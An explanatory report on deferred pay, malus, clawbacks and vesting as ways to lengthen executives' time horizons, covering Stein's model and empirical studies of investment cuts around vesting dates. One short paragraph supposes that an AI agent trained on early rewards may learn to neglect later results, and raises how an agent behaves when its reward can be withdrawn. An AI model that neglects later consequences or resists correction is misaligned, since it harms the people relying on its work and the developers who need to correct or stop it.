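# Deferred Pay, Malus and Clawbacks as Ways to Lengthen Executives' Time Horizons

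## Executive pay, its time horizon and the terms used

Deferred pay, malus and clawbacks are rules about when executives receive their pay and whether they keep it. Under deferral, a company pays part of an award some years after the work it rewards. Malus is the company's right to reduce or cancel that part before the executive receives it, and a clawback takes pay back afterwards. Companies adopt these rules, and bank regulators impose them, to encourage executives to consider results that will appear only years later.

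### Why owners care when pay arrives

Shareholders own a large company but hire executives to run it. The executives know far more about the business than shareholders do, and nobody can fully check their decisions. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), in their research survey *Executive Compensation*, trace concern about it to the start of the twentieth century, when the ownership of big companies separated from their control. An executive's own shareholding is usually too small to solve this problem. In 2014 the median chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had an effective stake of 0.34%, counting both shares and options. A chief executive with that stake who took $1 million of company money in private perks would lose only about $3,400 on that stake.

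British institutional investors' *Remuneration Principles* (2022) name time horizons as one point on which executives and shareholders can differ. A person's time horizon is how far into the future results matter to their goals. A pension fund may hold a company's shares for decades, while the company's chief executive may be gone in five years.

Suppose the chief executive of a drug company cuts the research budget by $50 million. This year's profit rises by about that much, but the company loses drugs that might have reached the market in ten years, under a different chief executive. The cut also increases the current chief executive's bonus if the bonus depends on this year's profit. Tonello's *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* reports that about 90% of US listed companies use profit measures in their annual bonus plans.

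Paying executives in shares does not fully solve the problem, because a share price, which ought to reflect profits far into the future, can reflect only what investors know. Investors see the higher profit at once but may not learn about the abandoned research for years, and an executive who is free to sell can do so in the meantime. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) therefore argue in *Equity Vesting and Investment* that the temptation comes from the shares an executive expects to sell soon, and that the total holding is a poor guide to it. For example, an executive might own $20 million of shares, plan to sell $2 million of them this quarter and keep the rest for a decade. A manoeuvre that raises the price by 10% for a few months earns her $200,000. If it also damages the company, her other $18 million of shares loses value later.

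Economists call it myopia, or short-termism, when a manager gives up long-run value to improve results that others see and reward soon. Edmans and colleagues cite a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in which 78% of executives admitted they would sacrifice long-term value to meet an earnings target.

All of this assumes that pay motivates executives, but the company directors and investors whom Edmans, Gosling and Jenter surveyed in *CEO Compensation* rated intrinsic motivation and reputation as stronger motivators than incentive pay. The timing of pay is therefore one influence among several, and perhaps not the largest.

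A similar question arises for AI agents because developers train them with rewards. An agent rewarded only for early results may learn to neglect later ones. Developers also need to be able to correct or stop such an agent, so it matters how the agent behaves when someone can withdraw its reward.

### The parts of a pay package

Most large companies build executive pay from the same few parts. Salary is fixed, and by 2014 it made up only about 13% of what an S&P 500 chief executive received. The annual bonus depends on the year's results, and the company pays it in cash or partly in shares. Any other sizeable part is a long-term award, usually of shares or rights to shares.

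Consultants at the pay advisory firm FW Cook sort these long-term awards into three types in FW Cook's *2024 Top 250 Report* (2024):

- **Restricted shares** become the executive's if she is still employed on a set date. Many companies grant restricted stock units instead, which are promises to deliver a share on that date. Either way the award keeps some value even if the share price falls.
- **Options** are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. An option to buy at $50 yields $20 when the share stands at $70, and nothing when it stands at $45.
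- **Performance shares** depend on targets as well as on time. The company promises a target number of shares and delivers more or fewer according to, say, its profit, or its total shareholder return (the rise in the share price plus dividends) compared with that of its rivals. Three years is the usual measuring period.

At the 250 large US companies in the 2024 report, the average chief executive received 61% of long-term award value in performance awards, 23% in restricted shares and 16% in options. According to the survey by Edmans and colleagues, options fell from 49% of all pay for S&P 500 chief executives in 2000 to 16% in 2014, while restricted shares, including those with performance targets, rose from 7% to 44%. Options have kept declining since, and only 44% of the companies in FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Report* (2025) still granted them or their close equivalents.

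Batish (2026), in *2026 Equilar*, puts the median pay of S&P 500 chief executives at $17.7 million for 2025, with median stock awards of $10.9 million. Companies report what an award is worth on the day they grant it, which, as Tonello points out, is not what the executive takes home. Executives will never receive some of those shares, and others will be worth several times the reported value by the time they receive them.

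### Vesting: all at once or in instalments

Vesting is the moment when granted shares or options become the executive's to keep, sell or exercise, subject to any further ban on selling. (Strictly, options do not vest but become exercisable. Nearly everyone says "vest" for both.)

An award vests all on one day under cliff vesting and in instalments under graded vesting. Timken, an American maker of bearings, used both in 2025, according to *Note 15* of its accounts. Its performance-based units vest together three years after the grant, while its time-based units generally vest a quarter each year, starting on the first anniversary. An executive granted 1,000 units of each kind in 2025 would receive 1,000 in 2028 under the cliff schedule and 250 a year from 2026 to 2029 under the graded one.

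The graded schedule runs a year longer than the cliff, but its average wait is shorter, at two and a half years rather than three. Researchers summarise a whole pay package with this kind of average, weighted by the value of each part, and call it pay duration. Pay duration does not show how many shares become saleable at once, which matters for myopia. A cliff makes a large block of shares saleable on one known date, while instalments release the same shares in smaller blocks on several dates.

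Three years has become the normal horizon for time-based awards in America. Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season*, reports that fewer than 10% of S&P 500 companies give time-based awards with a longer horizon, and that this proportion has fallen in recent years. Some investors are pushing for longer horizons. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote, now counts it in a company's favour if the vesting period and any later holding requirement on a time-based award total at least five years. British investors have expected five years for some time, and a law firm's note, Stephenson Harwood's *Investment Association remuneration principles updated October 2024* (2024), confirms that they still do.

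### One award from grant to sale

An example with dates makes the terms easier to tell apart. A hypothetical chief executive earns a bonus for 2025, half paid in cash and half granted as 100,000 shares worth £10 each. The shares are deferred for three years, as in Rolls-Royce's *Remuneration Policy*, which puts half of any bonus into shares for that period. The executive then cannot sell them for another two years. This restriction comes from the same company's long-term plan, which adds a two-year holding period to three years of measured performance. The contract is also assumed to allow clawback for six years from the grant.

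| Date | What happens | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The executive does the work | Set a lower bonus, or none |
| 1 March 2026 | Grant: the company promises 100,000 shares | Malus becomes possible |
| March 2026 to February 2029 | Deferral: the executive waits | Malus: cancel some or all of the shares |
| 1 March 2029 | Vesting: the shares become hers | Malus ends and clawback begins |
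| March 2029 to February 2031 | Retention period: she owns the shares but may not sell | Clawback of the shares |
| June 2031 | Sale | Clawback of their value, until 1 March 2032 |

Malus applies before an award vests, and clawback applies afterwards. During the retention period the executive cannot sell her shares, so it may feel to her much like the deferral period before it. But the shares have vested and belong to her, so the company would need a clawback to recover them in 2030.

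Deferral in shares also exposes the executive to changes in the share price. If the price falls from £10 to £8 by March 2029, she receives shares worth £800,000 instead of £1 million, even though nobody has cancelled any of them. The retention period keeps her exposed for two more years. If the company had deferred a fixed sum in cash, she would have waited just as long, but only malus, a clawback or the company's collapse could have cost her money.

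Companies do not always use both a deferral period and a retention period. In *Remuneration* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor, expects a retention period of at least one year on shares that a bank awards upfront, but does not expect one on shares that the bank has already deferred.

### Four notions that people confuse

Deferral determines when an executive is paid, while performance conditions determine how much. One can exist without the other, as in a deferred bonus. Under the rules in *Corporate governance*, from the oil and gas company Capricorn Energy, deferred bonus shares normally vest about three years after the grant if the executive is still employed, with no further targets to meet. The results of the bonus year have already fixed the number of shares. With performance shares, by contrast, the number is not fixed until the measuring period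 ends.

Malus and performance conditions can both leave an executive with fewer shares on the vesting date, but they reduce the award in different ways. A performance condition is a formula that the company publishes in advance. For example, a stated part of the award lapses if the return to shareholders falls below a stated level. Malus instead requires someone, usually the board's pay committee, to decide whether an event such as misconduct, a serious error or a failure of risk management justifies a cut, and how large the cut should be. An executive who hits every target can still lose the award to malus if it turns out that she hit them by hiding losses.

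Malus applies before an award vests, while the company still holds the shares and can decline to deliver them. Clawback applies after vesting, so the company has to recover the shares or their value from an executive who may have sold them, paid tax on them, spent the rest and moved to another employer.

The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that people often use "malus" and "clawback" interchangeably. The retailer Wickes, in its bonus plan rules, defines "Malus & Clawback" as a single obligation to repay. American writers mostly say "clawback" alone. Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018), in *Not all clawbacks are the same*, use it for provisions that let a company recoup pay after executive misbehaviour or a restatement, which is a company's correction of financial statements it has already published. In this report, malus means a cut before the executive receives the award, and clawback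 means recovery after it.

### Leaving before the vesting date

An executive can also lose deferred pay by resigning. Plans distinguish good leavers, who keep their unvested awards, from bad leavers, who forfeit them. Definitions vary by plan, but good leavers usually include those who leave because of death, ill health or redundancy, and bad leavers usually include those who resign to join a competitor or are dismissed for misconduct. Drax, a British power company, defers 40% of each bonus into shares, normally for three years, under its *Remuneration Policy* (2023). The shares lapse when an executive leaves, unless the executive meets the policy's definition of a good leaver.

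This kind of forfeiture differs from malus because it requires no finding about the quality of past work. An executive who did everything right still loses the shares if she leaves for a reason that triggers forfeiture. The survey by Edmans and colleagues cites an estimate by Dahiya and Yermack that, for chief executives over 65 who expect to retire within a year, rules that cancel awards on retirement cut the value of new options by more than half and the value of total pay by a quarter.

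How a plan treats good leavers also affects the time horizon. If a retired executive's awards vest on their original dates, she still has a stake in how the company does under her successor. If they all vest on the day she leaves, her interest in the company's future can end that day. This is a problem because the results of her last decisions are the most likely to appear after she has left.

### Two test cases

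In the imagined example, the company cancels all 100,000 shares on 28 February 2029, one day before vesting, because it has discovered that the executive concealed a safety problem in 2025. This is malus because the award has not vested, even though she did the work more than three years earlier and has probably long counted the shares as hers. A day later, taking the shares back would have been clawback. An investigation can easily take longer than the time left before vesting, so the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to freeze the vesting of awards to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a cut, until they have reached a decision and told the employee.

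Suppose that nobody discovers the problem until October 2031. The executive sold the shares in June at £14 and has since retired. She has no shares left to return, so the company demands money, which is a clawback. It can still do this after the sale and her retirement because the six-year period in her contract has five months left to run. The shares were worth £1 million at the grant, £800,000 at vesting and £1.4 million at the sale. Unless the contract says which value applies, the two sides could disagree by as much as £600,000 over what she owes.

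## Why delaying pay should make executives more patient, and what delay costs

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that executives can go on sacrificing long-run value even when investors expect them to and price the shares correctly. Many economists once dismissed worries about short-termism because they reasoned that if executives often cut research to improve this year's profit, investors would learn to distrust the profit and executives would gain nothing from the cuts.

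### Stein's model

In Stein's model, a company's profit has a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a one-off part. Investors see only the total. When profit rises by a dollar, they assume that some fraction, α, will recur every year. This fraction is close to zero if most changes in profit are one-off and close to one if most of them last. An extra dollar every year for ever is worth 1/r today, where r is the return investors require, so each extra dollar of profit adds α/r to the value of the company.

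The executive can secretly "borrow" from next year's profit. She raises this year's profit by b, for instance by dropping a good investment, and the company gives up c(b) next year. The first dollar costs the company 1 + r next year, so the company breaks even on it. Each further dollar costs more because she has to drop better and better investments, so the company is worth most when she borrows nothing.

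After the year's results she sells a fraction w of her shares and keeps the rest. Borrowing another dollar adds a dollar to profit now and raises the price of the shares she sells. It also lowers next year's profit by c′(b), the cost of that last dollar, but she bears this loss only on the shares she keeps. She goes on borrowing until the gain and the loss balance:

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − w) × (1 + wα/r)

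If she sells nothing, the right-hand side is just 1 + r and she doesn't borrow. The more she sells, the more she borrows.

Stein interprets c′(b) − 1 as the return a project must offer before the executive will fund it. If r is 10% and α is one half, an executive who sells no shares accepts any project that returns more than 10%, while one who sells just 5% of her shares each year rejects any project that returns less than about 45%. If α is only 0.1, that second threshold falls to about 22%. Stein uses this difference to explain why young biotechnology companies, whose current profits reveal little about their future, can lose money for years without much pressure from the stock market.

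### Why the cuts continue when investors expect them

A simpler example shows why investors' suspicion doesn't help. A company is worth $100 million, and its chief executive owns 1% of it. Cutting a research programme would eventually reduce the company's value by $3 million, but it would raise this year's profit. Investors who did not suspect the cut would take the higher profit as a sign of a stronger business and value the company at $106 million.

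The executive gains her share of the $6 million on the stock she sells now and loses her share of the $3 million on the stock she keeps. She profits from the cut when 6w is greater than 3(1 − w), or when w is above one third. If she sells half her stake, she makes $30,000 on the shares she sells and loses $15,000 on the rest. If she sells a quarter, she makes $15,000 and loses $22,500, so she doesn't cut the research.

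Now suppose investors do expect a cut. They subtract $9 million from the value they would otherwise infer from the profit, which brings $106 million down to the true figure of $97 million. But they can't see the research budget, so they subtract the same $9 million even if she has kept the programme.

| Investors expect | She | Market value now | Eventual value | Her stake, if she sells half now |
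|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | keeps the research | $100m | $100m | $1,000,000 |
| No cut | cuts it | $106m | $97m | $1,015,000 |
| A cut | keeps the research | $91m | $100m | $955,000 |
| A cut | cuts it | $97m | $97m | $970,000 |

Cutting the research leaves her $15,000 better off whatever investors expect. Investors can work this out, so they expect the cut, and the company ends up in the last row. Investors aren't fooled and the price is right, yet the executive and the other shareholders are all worse off than in the first row. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each make their own best choice and get a result they both dislike. The executive would gladly promise to keep the research if investors had some way to check.

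Longer vesting can act as that promise. If she cannot sell three quarters of her stake until the damage has become visible, w is at most one quarter and she no longer gains from the cut. Investors who know her vesting schedule then have no reason to expect a cut, and the company can reach the outcome in the first row. Edmans and colleagues test this reasoning by using the shares that vest in each quarter as a proxy for the shares an executive plans to sell.

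Vesting rules control only part of w, however. In Stein's model, w can also stand for the chance of a takeover that forces managers to give up their shares at the market price, or for a company's need to raise money by issuing stock. Five-year vesting doesn't make the current share price matter less to a company that must sell new shares next spring.

The model also depends on investors being unable to see the cut. Research is an imperfect example because companies report spending on it separately. Stein's own examples include extra attention to clients and low prices that win customers for later. These investments look like higher costs or weaker sales in the accounts. Myopia is therefore hard to measure, because executives are least likely to sacrifice the investments that researchers can count most easily, such as factories.

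Stein was partly responding to the economist Michael Jensen, who argued that myopia arises when managers care too little about the share price. Jensen pointed out that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investment, which suggests that the market welcomes long-term spending. Stein replied that myopic managers would produce the same pattern. If they approve only projects that return 45%, every project they announce is excellent news, so the price rises even if they have turned down other worthwhile projects.

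Investors may also learn something useful from some cuts in investment. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers who know whether a setback to their company will last. Those whose trouble is temporary cut investment to raise profit and show investors that the company is sound, while the strongest companies don't need to. The cut still costs the company something, but investors learn from it, unlike in Stein's model.

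### How long to wait

Stein's model gives a reason to delay pay but doesn't specify how long the delay should be. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out when a company should pay an executive whose decisions take years to prove good or bad. Waiting gives the company more evidence about what the executive did. It also costs money, because the executive is less patient than the company and must be promised more to make up for the wait.

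Suppose a bank wants an executive to build a loan business carefully. Being careful costs her the equivalent of $1 million in effort and lost perks. A careful business fails at a rate of 5% a year and a careless one at 25%. The bank offers her a bonus, to be paid on a chosen date if the business has not failed by then.

After one year, a careless business is still 82% as likely to have survived as a careful one, so carelessness costs her only 18% of the bonus's expected value. The bonus must be worth $5.5 million to her for that loss to outweigh $1 million. After eight years, carelessness costs her 80% of the value, so a bonus worth about $1.3 million is enough. If her annual discount rate is five percentage points higher than the bank's, the costs are as follows.

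| Years until payment | Part of the bonus's value lost through carelessness | What the bonus must be worth to her | Cost to the bank in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | $5.5m | $5.8m |
| 3 | 45% | $2.2m | $2.6m |
| 5 | 63% | $1.6m | $2.0m |
| 8 | 80% | $1.3m | $1.9m |
| 15 | 95% | $1.1m | $2.2m |

Eight years is about the cheapest. By then little uncertainty remains, so each further year adds less evidence while the charge for her impatience keeps growing. Hoffmann and colleagues state the general rule in the 2019 working version of the paper. They write I(t) for the informativeness of the evidence at time t (the second column of the table) and Δr for the gap between the two discount rates. The best date is the one at which

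d log I(t)/dt = Δr

The company should wait as long as its evidence is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of impatience. If the gap in the example were ten points instead of five, the best date would be after about five and a half years.

This rule applies when the company is free to choose how much the package is worth, but often it isn't, because the executive has other offers. If the bank must give her a package worth $2.5 million, carelessness needs to cost her only 40% of it, and paying her after about two and a half years achieves that. According to the model, an executive with good outside offers should therefore wait less, and one who is harder to supervise should wait longer. A longer wait may also make sense for a business whose results become clear late, such as drug research, but only if the company isn't already paying more than the incentive requires.

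When Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the executive also dislikes risk, a single payment date stops being best. The company then spreads payments over several dates and outcomes, and she must show better performance to earn the same amount later. (They examine compulsory deferral by regulators in a separate model.)

### An account that keeps vesting after retirement

A chief executive makes new decisions every year until she leaves, so a model with one decision and one payment date is too simple. In *Dynamic CEO Compensation*, Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues model a whole career in which she chooses how hard to work, can save privately and can raise current returns at the expense of later ones. The cheapest contract that controls all three is fairly easy to run. The company puts her expected future pay into a "dynamic incentive account", part in company shares and the rest in cash, and she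 can withdraw only a certain percentage each year.

The company also adjusts the mix of shares and cash as the share price moves. In their example, a chief executive with a $10 million package can take a week's holiday, which is worth 6% of her pay to her, or work on a project that would raise the value of the company by 10%. With $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash, she gains $600,000 from working, the same as the holiday is worth. If the share price then halves, she has $3 million in shares and $7 million in all, so the holiday is worth $420,000 but the project gains her only $300,000. The account uses $1.2 million of her cash to buy shares, which brings her holding to $4.2 million and her gain from the project to $420,000. Because she pays full value for the extra shares, she is not rewarded for the bad year, as executives are when a company resets the price of their options after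 a fall.

Delay alone would not have fixed this problem. A ten-year wait to exercise options gives an executive a long horizon, but options that have become nearly worthless provide hardly any incentive.

Gradual vesting also has to continue after retirement. Edmans and colleagues give an example of someone who works for three years and is paid for five. A one-point rise in the company's return in year three adds a third of a percent to her pay in each of years three, four and five. If she could raise that year's return by 0.8 points through a trick that takes one point off the return in year four, she would gain 0.8% of a year's pay over the three years. The contract therefore cuts her pay by 0.4% in both year four and year five for a one-point fall in year four, so the trick gains her nothing. If the harm from such tricks can stay hidden for five years, the account needs to stay partly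 tied to the company's return for five years after she leaves.

That example leaves out impatience. An executive who discounts the future cares less about a loss next year than about an equal gain now, so her contract has to give later returns more weight than current ones. The more impatient she is, the more her pay must depend on the share price after she retires.

Edmans and colleagues prefer gradual vesting to clawbacks because it prevents premature payments instead of trying to recover them, and because it needs no decision by the board. The argument is strong when the damage reaches the share price before the executive's last withdrawal. It is weaker when the harm emerges very late, or when an executive has broken rules without much effect on the price, because vesting cannot single out her conduct.

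### Bebchuk and Fried's limits on selling

The law professors Bebchuk and Fried (2010), in *Paying for Long-Term Performance*, reached similar conclusions by verbal argument and turned them into rules a board could adopt. In their 2009 draft, shares vest as soon as the executive has done the year's work, but the executive must then hold them for a retention period. Early sales make executives focus on the current price and force the company to grant new shares to replace the ones sold, which dilutes other shareholders' stakes.

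Some reformers wanted executives to hold their shares until retirement. Citigroup already required its senior managers to keep 75% of their net shares until they left those posts. Bebchuk and Fried objected that such a rule rewards leaving. A chief executive who knows that the shares are overpriced can sell everything by resigning, and the most successful executives are the most tempted because they hold the most shares. An executive who plans to leave next year also has only a one-year horizon under this rule. When Warren Buffett invested in Goldman Sachs, he addressed this problem by restricting its top executives' share sales for three years after they left.

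Bebchuk and Fried preferred sale dates that do not depend on retirement. The 2009 draft suggests a fixed period after vesting, perhaps ten years. By 2010 they had settled on two limits, set out in *Principles for Tying Equity Compensation to Long-Term Performance*. Each grant becomes saleable gradually, starting some time after it vests. The executive may also sell no more than a set percentage of her saleable holding in any year, including for a number of years after retirement. Their proposal allows sales to cover the tax due at vesting, and it bans hedging, which would let an executive avoid the effect of the wait.

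The yearly cap directly limits Stein's w. With a cap of 20%, the executive in the research example cannot sell a third of her stake in one year, so she does not profit from the cut if its effects show within that year. If the effects stay hidden for two years, she can sell 20% and then 20% of what remains, 36% in all, and the cut becomes profitable for her. A cap that works for a retailer could therefore be far too loose for a drug company.

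Bebchuk and Fried's proposals also require retired executives to bear the results of their successors' decisions. They saw little merit in objections to this. By their figures, only 30% of the movement in a company's share price comes from factors specific to the company, and the current chief executive causes only part of that, so pay in shares always depends mostly on things she can't control. This is a fair answer to the charge that the risk is a new kind of unfairness, but the risk is still a drawback of delaying pay.

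### What longer delay costs

An executive usually has much of her wealth in one company and can't spread the risk as an investor can. A share that she must hold for seven years is therefore worth less to her than to a pension fund, and she will want more shares or a higher salary to make up the difference. This premium also appears in *Dynamic CEO Compensation*, where a contract that makes pay more sensitive to returns in order to prevent myopia must also raise the level of pay.

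Edmans and colleagues also describe earlier models in which executives can reduce their risk only by selling shares as they vest. In some of these, early vesting makes an executive more willing to take risky projects that are good for shareholders, because she has less to lose. Companies in such models may accept some myopia to get this benefit. In theory, an account that swaps shares for cash but keeps the cash locked up avoids that trade-off.

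The theory behind these accounts assumes that the executive stays for a fixed period. *Stock option vesting conditions, CEO turnover, and myopic investment* (Laux, 2012) allows the board to replace her partway through, and finds that long vesting can then increase short-term investment. An executive who would lose her unvested awards if dismissed wants good early results to keep her job.

In the research example, this effect is strong enough to make the executive cut research even when she can't sell any shares. Suppose none of her $1 million stake has vested, so w is zero. She has a 70% chance of keeping her job if she continues the research and an 80% chance if the cut improves this year's profit. Her stake is worth $700,000 on average if she continues the research and $776,000 (80% of $970,000) if she cuts it.

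The cause here is forfeiture, which Bebchuk and Fried's scheme largely avoids because the executive already owns the shares while she waits. By this reasoning, a long retention period after vesting is safer than a long deferral period before it. But she can leave for a competitor and take the shares with her. Laux also sees some value in short-term projects, because they show the board early how talented a chief executive is and help it decide whether to replace her. In a 2011 draft, Laux adds that the best vesting schedule must balance long-term investment against effort, so some myopia can remain even in a well-designed contract.

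Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, reach a similar result for the end of a career. Their best contract defers pay but does not eliminate manipulation, which grows in the executive's last years in office. While she still has years to serve, shares that vest later discourage manipulation now and also encourage effort later. After she retires, there is no effort left to encourage, but she still wants a premium for carrying the risk, so the company pays for less protection against manipulation. Edmans and colleagues instead look for the cheapest contract that prevents myopia completely, arguing that the damage to a large company far exceeds one person's pay. That argument is less convincing when the company is smaller or the manipulation is milder.

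## What executives do when their shares are about to vest

Stein's model predicts that an executive will sacrifice more of the company's future when she is about to sell more of her shares. This is hard to test on real companies, because boards choose pay with the company's investment plans in mind. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans and colleagues cite a finding by Gopalan and colleagues that companies with more research and better growth prospects give executives longer pay durations. Longer durations may encourage research, but a drug company may also choose them because its research takes ten years. The correlation would then appear even if pay changed nobody's behaviour.

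Data on executives' share sales have a similar flaw. An executive who privately learns that the company's prospects have worsened has reason both to sell her shares and to cut investment, so the two can happen together without the sale causing the cut. Executives also sell shares for reasons unrelated to the business, such as to pay an unexpected household bill.

### Vesting dates as a natural experiment

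Edmans and colleagues used vesting dates to get around these problems. Most grants take three to five years to vest in full, and the board usually sets the schedule on the day of the grant. If shares vest in May 2009, the board may have set that date in May 2006, when it could hardly have known what the company's investment opportunities would be three years later. Vesting therefore works a little like an experiment, because it makes the executive care more about the share price in some quarters than in others, for reasons that have little to do with how the business is doing at the time. She also knows the date in advance, so she can prepare for it.

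To measure this pressure, Edmans and colleagues added up the value of the shares and options that vested for each chief executive in each quarter. In the last three months of 2008, for example, James McCann of the American retailer 1-800-Flowers had 20,000 options and an estimated 33,717 shares vest. An option gains less than a dollar when the share price rises by a dollar, so the researchers counted his options as about 16,300 shares. At $6.02 a share, his vesting equity came to about $301,000. He had none in the quarters just before and after.

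McCann already owned 36 million vested shares, worth more than $200 million, so it is not obvious why another $301,000 would change his behaviour. He is an extreme case, but the average chief executive in the sample had the equivalent of $70 million in vested shares, and only $785,000 vested in an average quarter. Edmans and colleagues argue that executives often cannot or do not want to let their holdings fall below a certain level. Many boards require a chief executive to own shares worth several times her salary, and some executives want to keep their votes or avoid appearing to lose confidence in the company. When new shares vest, executives can sell without falling below that level. Vesting also creates a tax bill, which an executive may pay by selling some of the shares.

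### The fall in investment

In 2006 American disclosure rules began to require companies to list each executive's outstanding grants individually. Edmans and colleagues used these lists to build 26,724 quarterly observations on 2,043 companies from 2007 to 2010, leaving out financial firms and utilities. They had to estimate some of the dates. Options were easy to date because they vest on anniversaries of the grant. For older share grants with unknown dates, they assumed that the company had made them at the same times of year as its later ones. No equity vested in 62% of the quarters.

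They measured investment in five ways, using research spending, two measures of spending on buildings and equipment, and combinations of these. They then tested whether each company's investment grew more slowly in quarters when more equity vested than in its other quarters. They adjusted for the chief executive's other pay, shareholdings, age and time in the job, and for the company's size, age, cash, debt, profits, recent share returns and market value relative to its assets.

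All five measures grew more slowly when more equity vested. Edmans and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in vesting equity (a typical amount of variation, here about $2.3 million) was associated with an annualised fall in the growth of research plus net capital spending equal to 0.2% of the company's assets. They put this at 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. For the median company, with assets of $856 million, it comes to $1.8 million a year.

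The same increase in vesting is associated with the chief executive selling $140,000 more in shares during the quarter, 16% of the average amount. Chief executives therefore sell only about six cents of each extra dollar that vests, at least within that quarter. Investment has almost no relation to the sales that executives actually make. Edmans and colleagues attribute this to unplanned sales, which give executives no reason to cut investment beforehand. That is plausible, but it means the result depends on the sales that vesting predicts.

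Investment still falls when grants with performance conditions are excluded. Such grants could confuse cause and effect, since a cut in spending might raise profit and trigger the vesting. The result is weaker for the level of investment than for its growth, as only two of the five measures of the level show even a marginally significant fall. Edmans and colleagues suggest this is because slowing new hiring is easier than dismissing staff or abandoning a half-built factory.

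### Telling the market in time

A cut in spending this quarter raises profit that the company will not report until next quarter. An executive who wants to sell shares now therefore needs investors to learn of the higher profit before that report.

Analysts raise their profit forecasts during quarters with more vesting equity. Companies also issue positive earnings guidance, which is advance information from management about coming results, slightly more often. A one standard deviation increase in vesting goes with 0.04 more positive announcements per quarter and no change in negative ones. Share prices rise by 2.5% on average around a positive announcement. In vesting quarters with such announcements, chief executives make 56% of their share sales within the following 15 trading days, compared with 33% if they spread their sales evenly over the quarter.

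This clustering is weak evidence of intent. About 80% of guidance comes out with the previous quarter's results, and many companies only let executives trade in a short window after results. Edmans and colleagues point out that an executive gains from the higher price whether or not she chose the timing. They estimate the gain at about $24,000, or 2.5% of the average amount sold within 20 trading days of positive guidance. That is little for a chief executive, but they note that the gains from illegally backdating option grants were similar, and that directors attend more board meetings for fees of about $1,000. A large increase in vesting goes with an extra $140,000 of sales, on which a 2.5% gain would be only $3,500.

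Edmans and colleagues also expected executives with vesting equity to beat analysts' forecasts narrowly. An executive who hints at too much good news before selling risks missing the forecast later, while one who beats it easily could have hinted at more and sold at a higher price. They report that a one standard deviation increase in vesting raises the chance of beating the forecast by up to one cent, normally 11.1%, by four percentage points. But their regression estimates imply an increase of about a third of a percentage point, significant only at the 10% level. The coefficient for beating the forecast by more than a cent is nearly as large, though not statistically significant, so the evidence for narrow beats in particular is weak.

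### Myopia, pruning or timing

The fall in investment could reflect myopia, as Stein's model suggests. It could also be efficient, if chief executives tend to invest too much and the prospect of selling shares makes them drop their worst projects. Or boards might have scheduled vesting for quarters when they expected few good investment opportunities, and then vesting would not be the cause of the fall.

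The timing explanation requires boards to foresee a weak quarter years ahead. Edmans and colleagues tested it by counting only grants at least two years old, and all five measures of investment still fell. The pattern is also clearer at older and larger companies, whereas deliberate timing should make it strongest at companies with many opportunities to protect. The rise in analysts' forecasts also fits this explanation poorly, because analysts should already know about a slowdown that the board predicted years before.

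Efficient pruning is harder to rule out, because researchers can see how much a company invests but not whether the abandoned projects were any good. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of a drive for efficiency, but sales growth, the cost of goods sold and operating expenses did not change with vesting. Large shareholders have the most reason to look past a single quarter's profit, and the cuts were concentrated at companies with few of them. On the broadest measure of investment, the cuts were also concentrated among older chief executives, who have less of a career left to damage. These results fit myopia better than pruning, although the researchers accept that large shareholders could either increase or reduce efficient cuts.

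They also checked whether investment recovered, because an executive who cut a wasteful project would have no reason to restart it. The table shows their estimates for research plus net capital spending, applied to a company with $856 million of assets and an extra $2.3 million of vesting equity.

| Quarter | Change in investment from the quarter before | Investment compared with its level before vesting |
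|---|---|---|
| Vesting quarter | −$445,000 | −$445,000 |
| One quarter later | −$8,000 | −$453,000 |
| Two quarters later | +$338,000 | −$115,000 |
| Three quarters later | +$38,000 | −$77,000 |

Only the changes in the vesting quarter and two quarters later are statistically significant. Edmans and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that companies postpone projects. But if a company only postponed spending, its investment would later rise above its old level as it caught up. In these estimates it doesn't, and the company ends the year having spent about $1.1 million less.

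Grants vest on anniversaries, so a company's vesting tends to fall in the same quarter every year and may also coincide with a seasonal dip in its spending. Edmans and colleagues allowed for seasonal patterns that all companies share, but that does not remove patterns specific to one company. A retailer that always spends less in the spring, when its grants vest, and more in the autumn would show a similar fall and recovery. Ladika and Sautner's study of accelerated option vesting, which Edmans and colleagues cite, relies on a one-time event and also found a fall in investment.

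### Share repurchases and acquisitions

Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, tried to distinguish harmful decisions from efficient ones by studying decisions whose results are easier to judge. One is the share repurchase, in which a company buys back its own shares, usually raising their price. A repurchase benefits the remaining shareholders if the shares were underpriced and hurts them if the shares were overpriced, and returns over the next few years show which was the case. Those returns can be used to judge the repurchase even if it did not cause them, because overpaying for shares is a mistake whatever makes them fall.

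The other decision is an acquisition, which has a clear announcement date and is big enough to account for a good part of a company's later returns. In June 2012 the American company Bazaarvoice bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The following January the Department of Justice brought an antitrust case that forced Bazaarvoice to give up PowerReviews, and the price fell below $7. Executives had written to one another that the purchase would eliminate their main competitor, so they may well have suspected that regulators would object.

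Edmans and colleagues collected data on monthly share repurchases from company filings for 2006 to 2015. A one standard deviation increase in vesting equity raised the chance of a repurchase in a given month by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 24.5%, and the amount repurchased by about $0.5 million. It also raised the chance of announcing an acquisition by 0.2 percentage points, from a base of 5.7%. The relationship was also present for cash acquisitions, which investors view more favorably than those paid for in shares.

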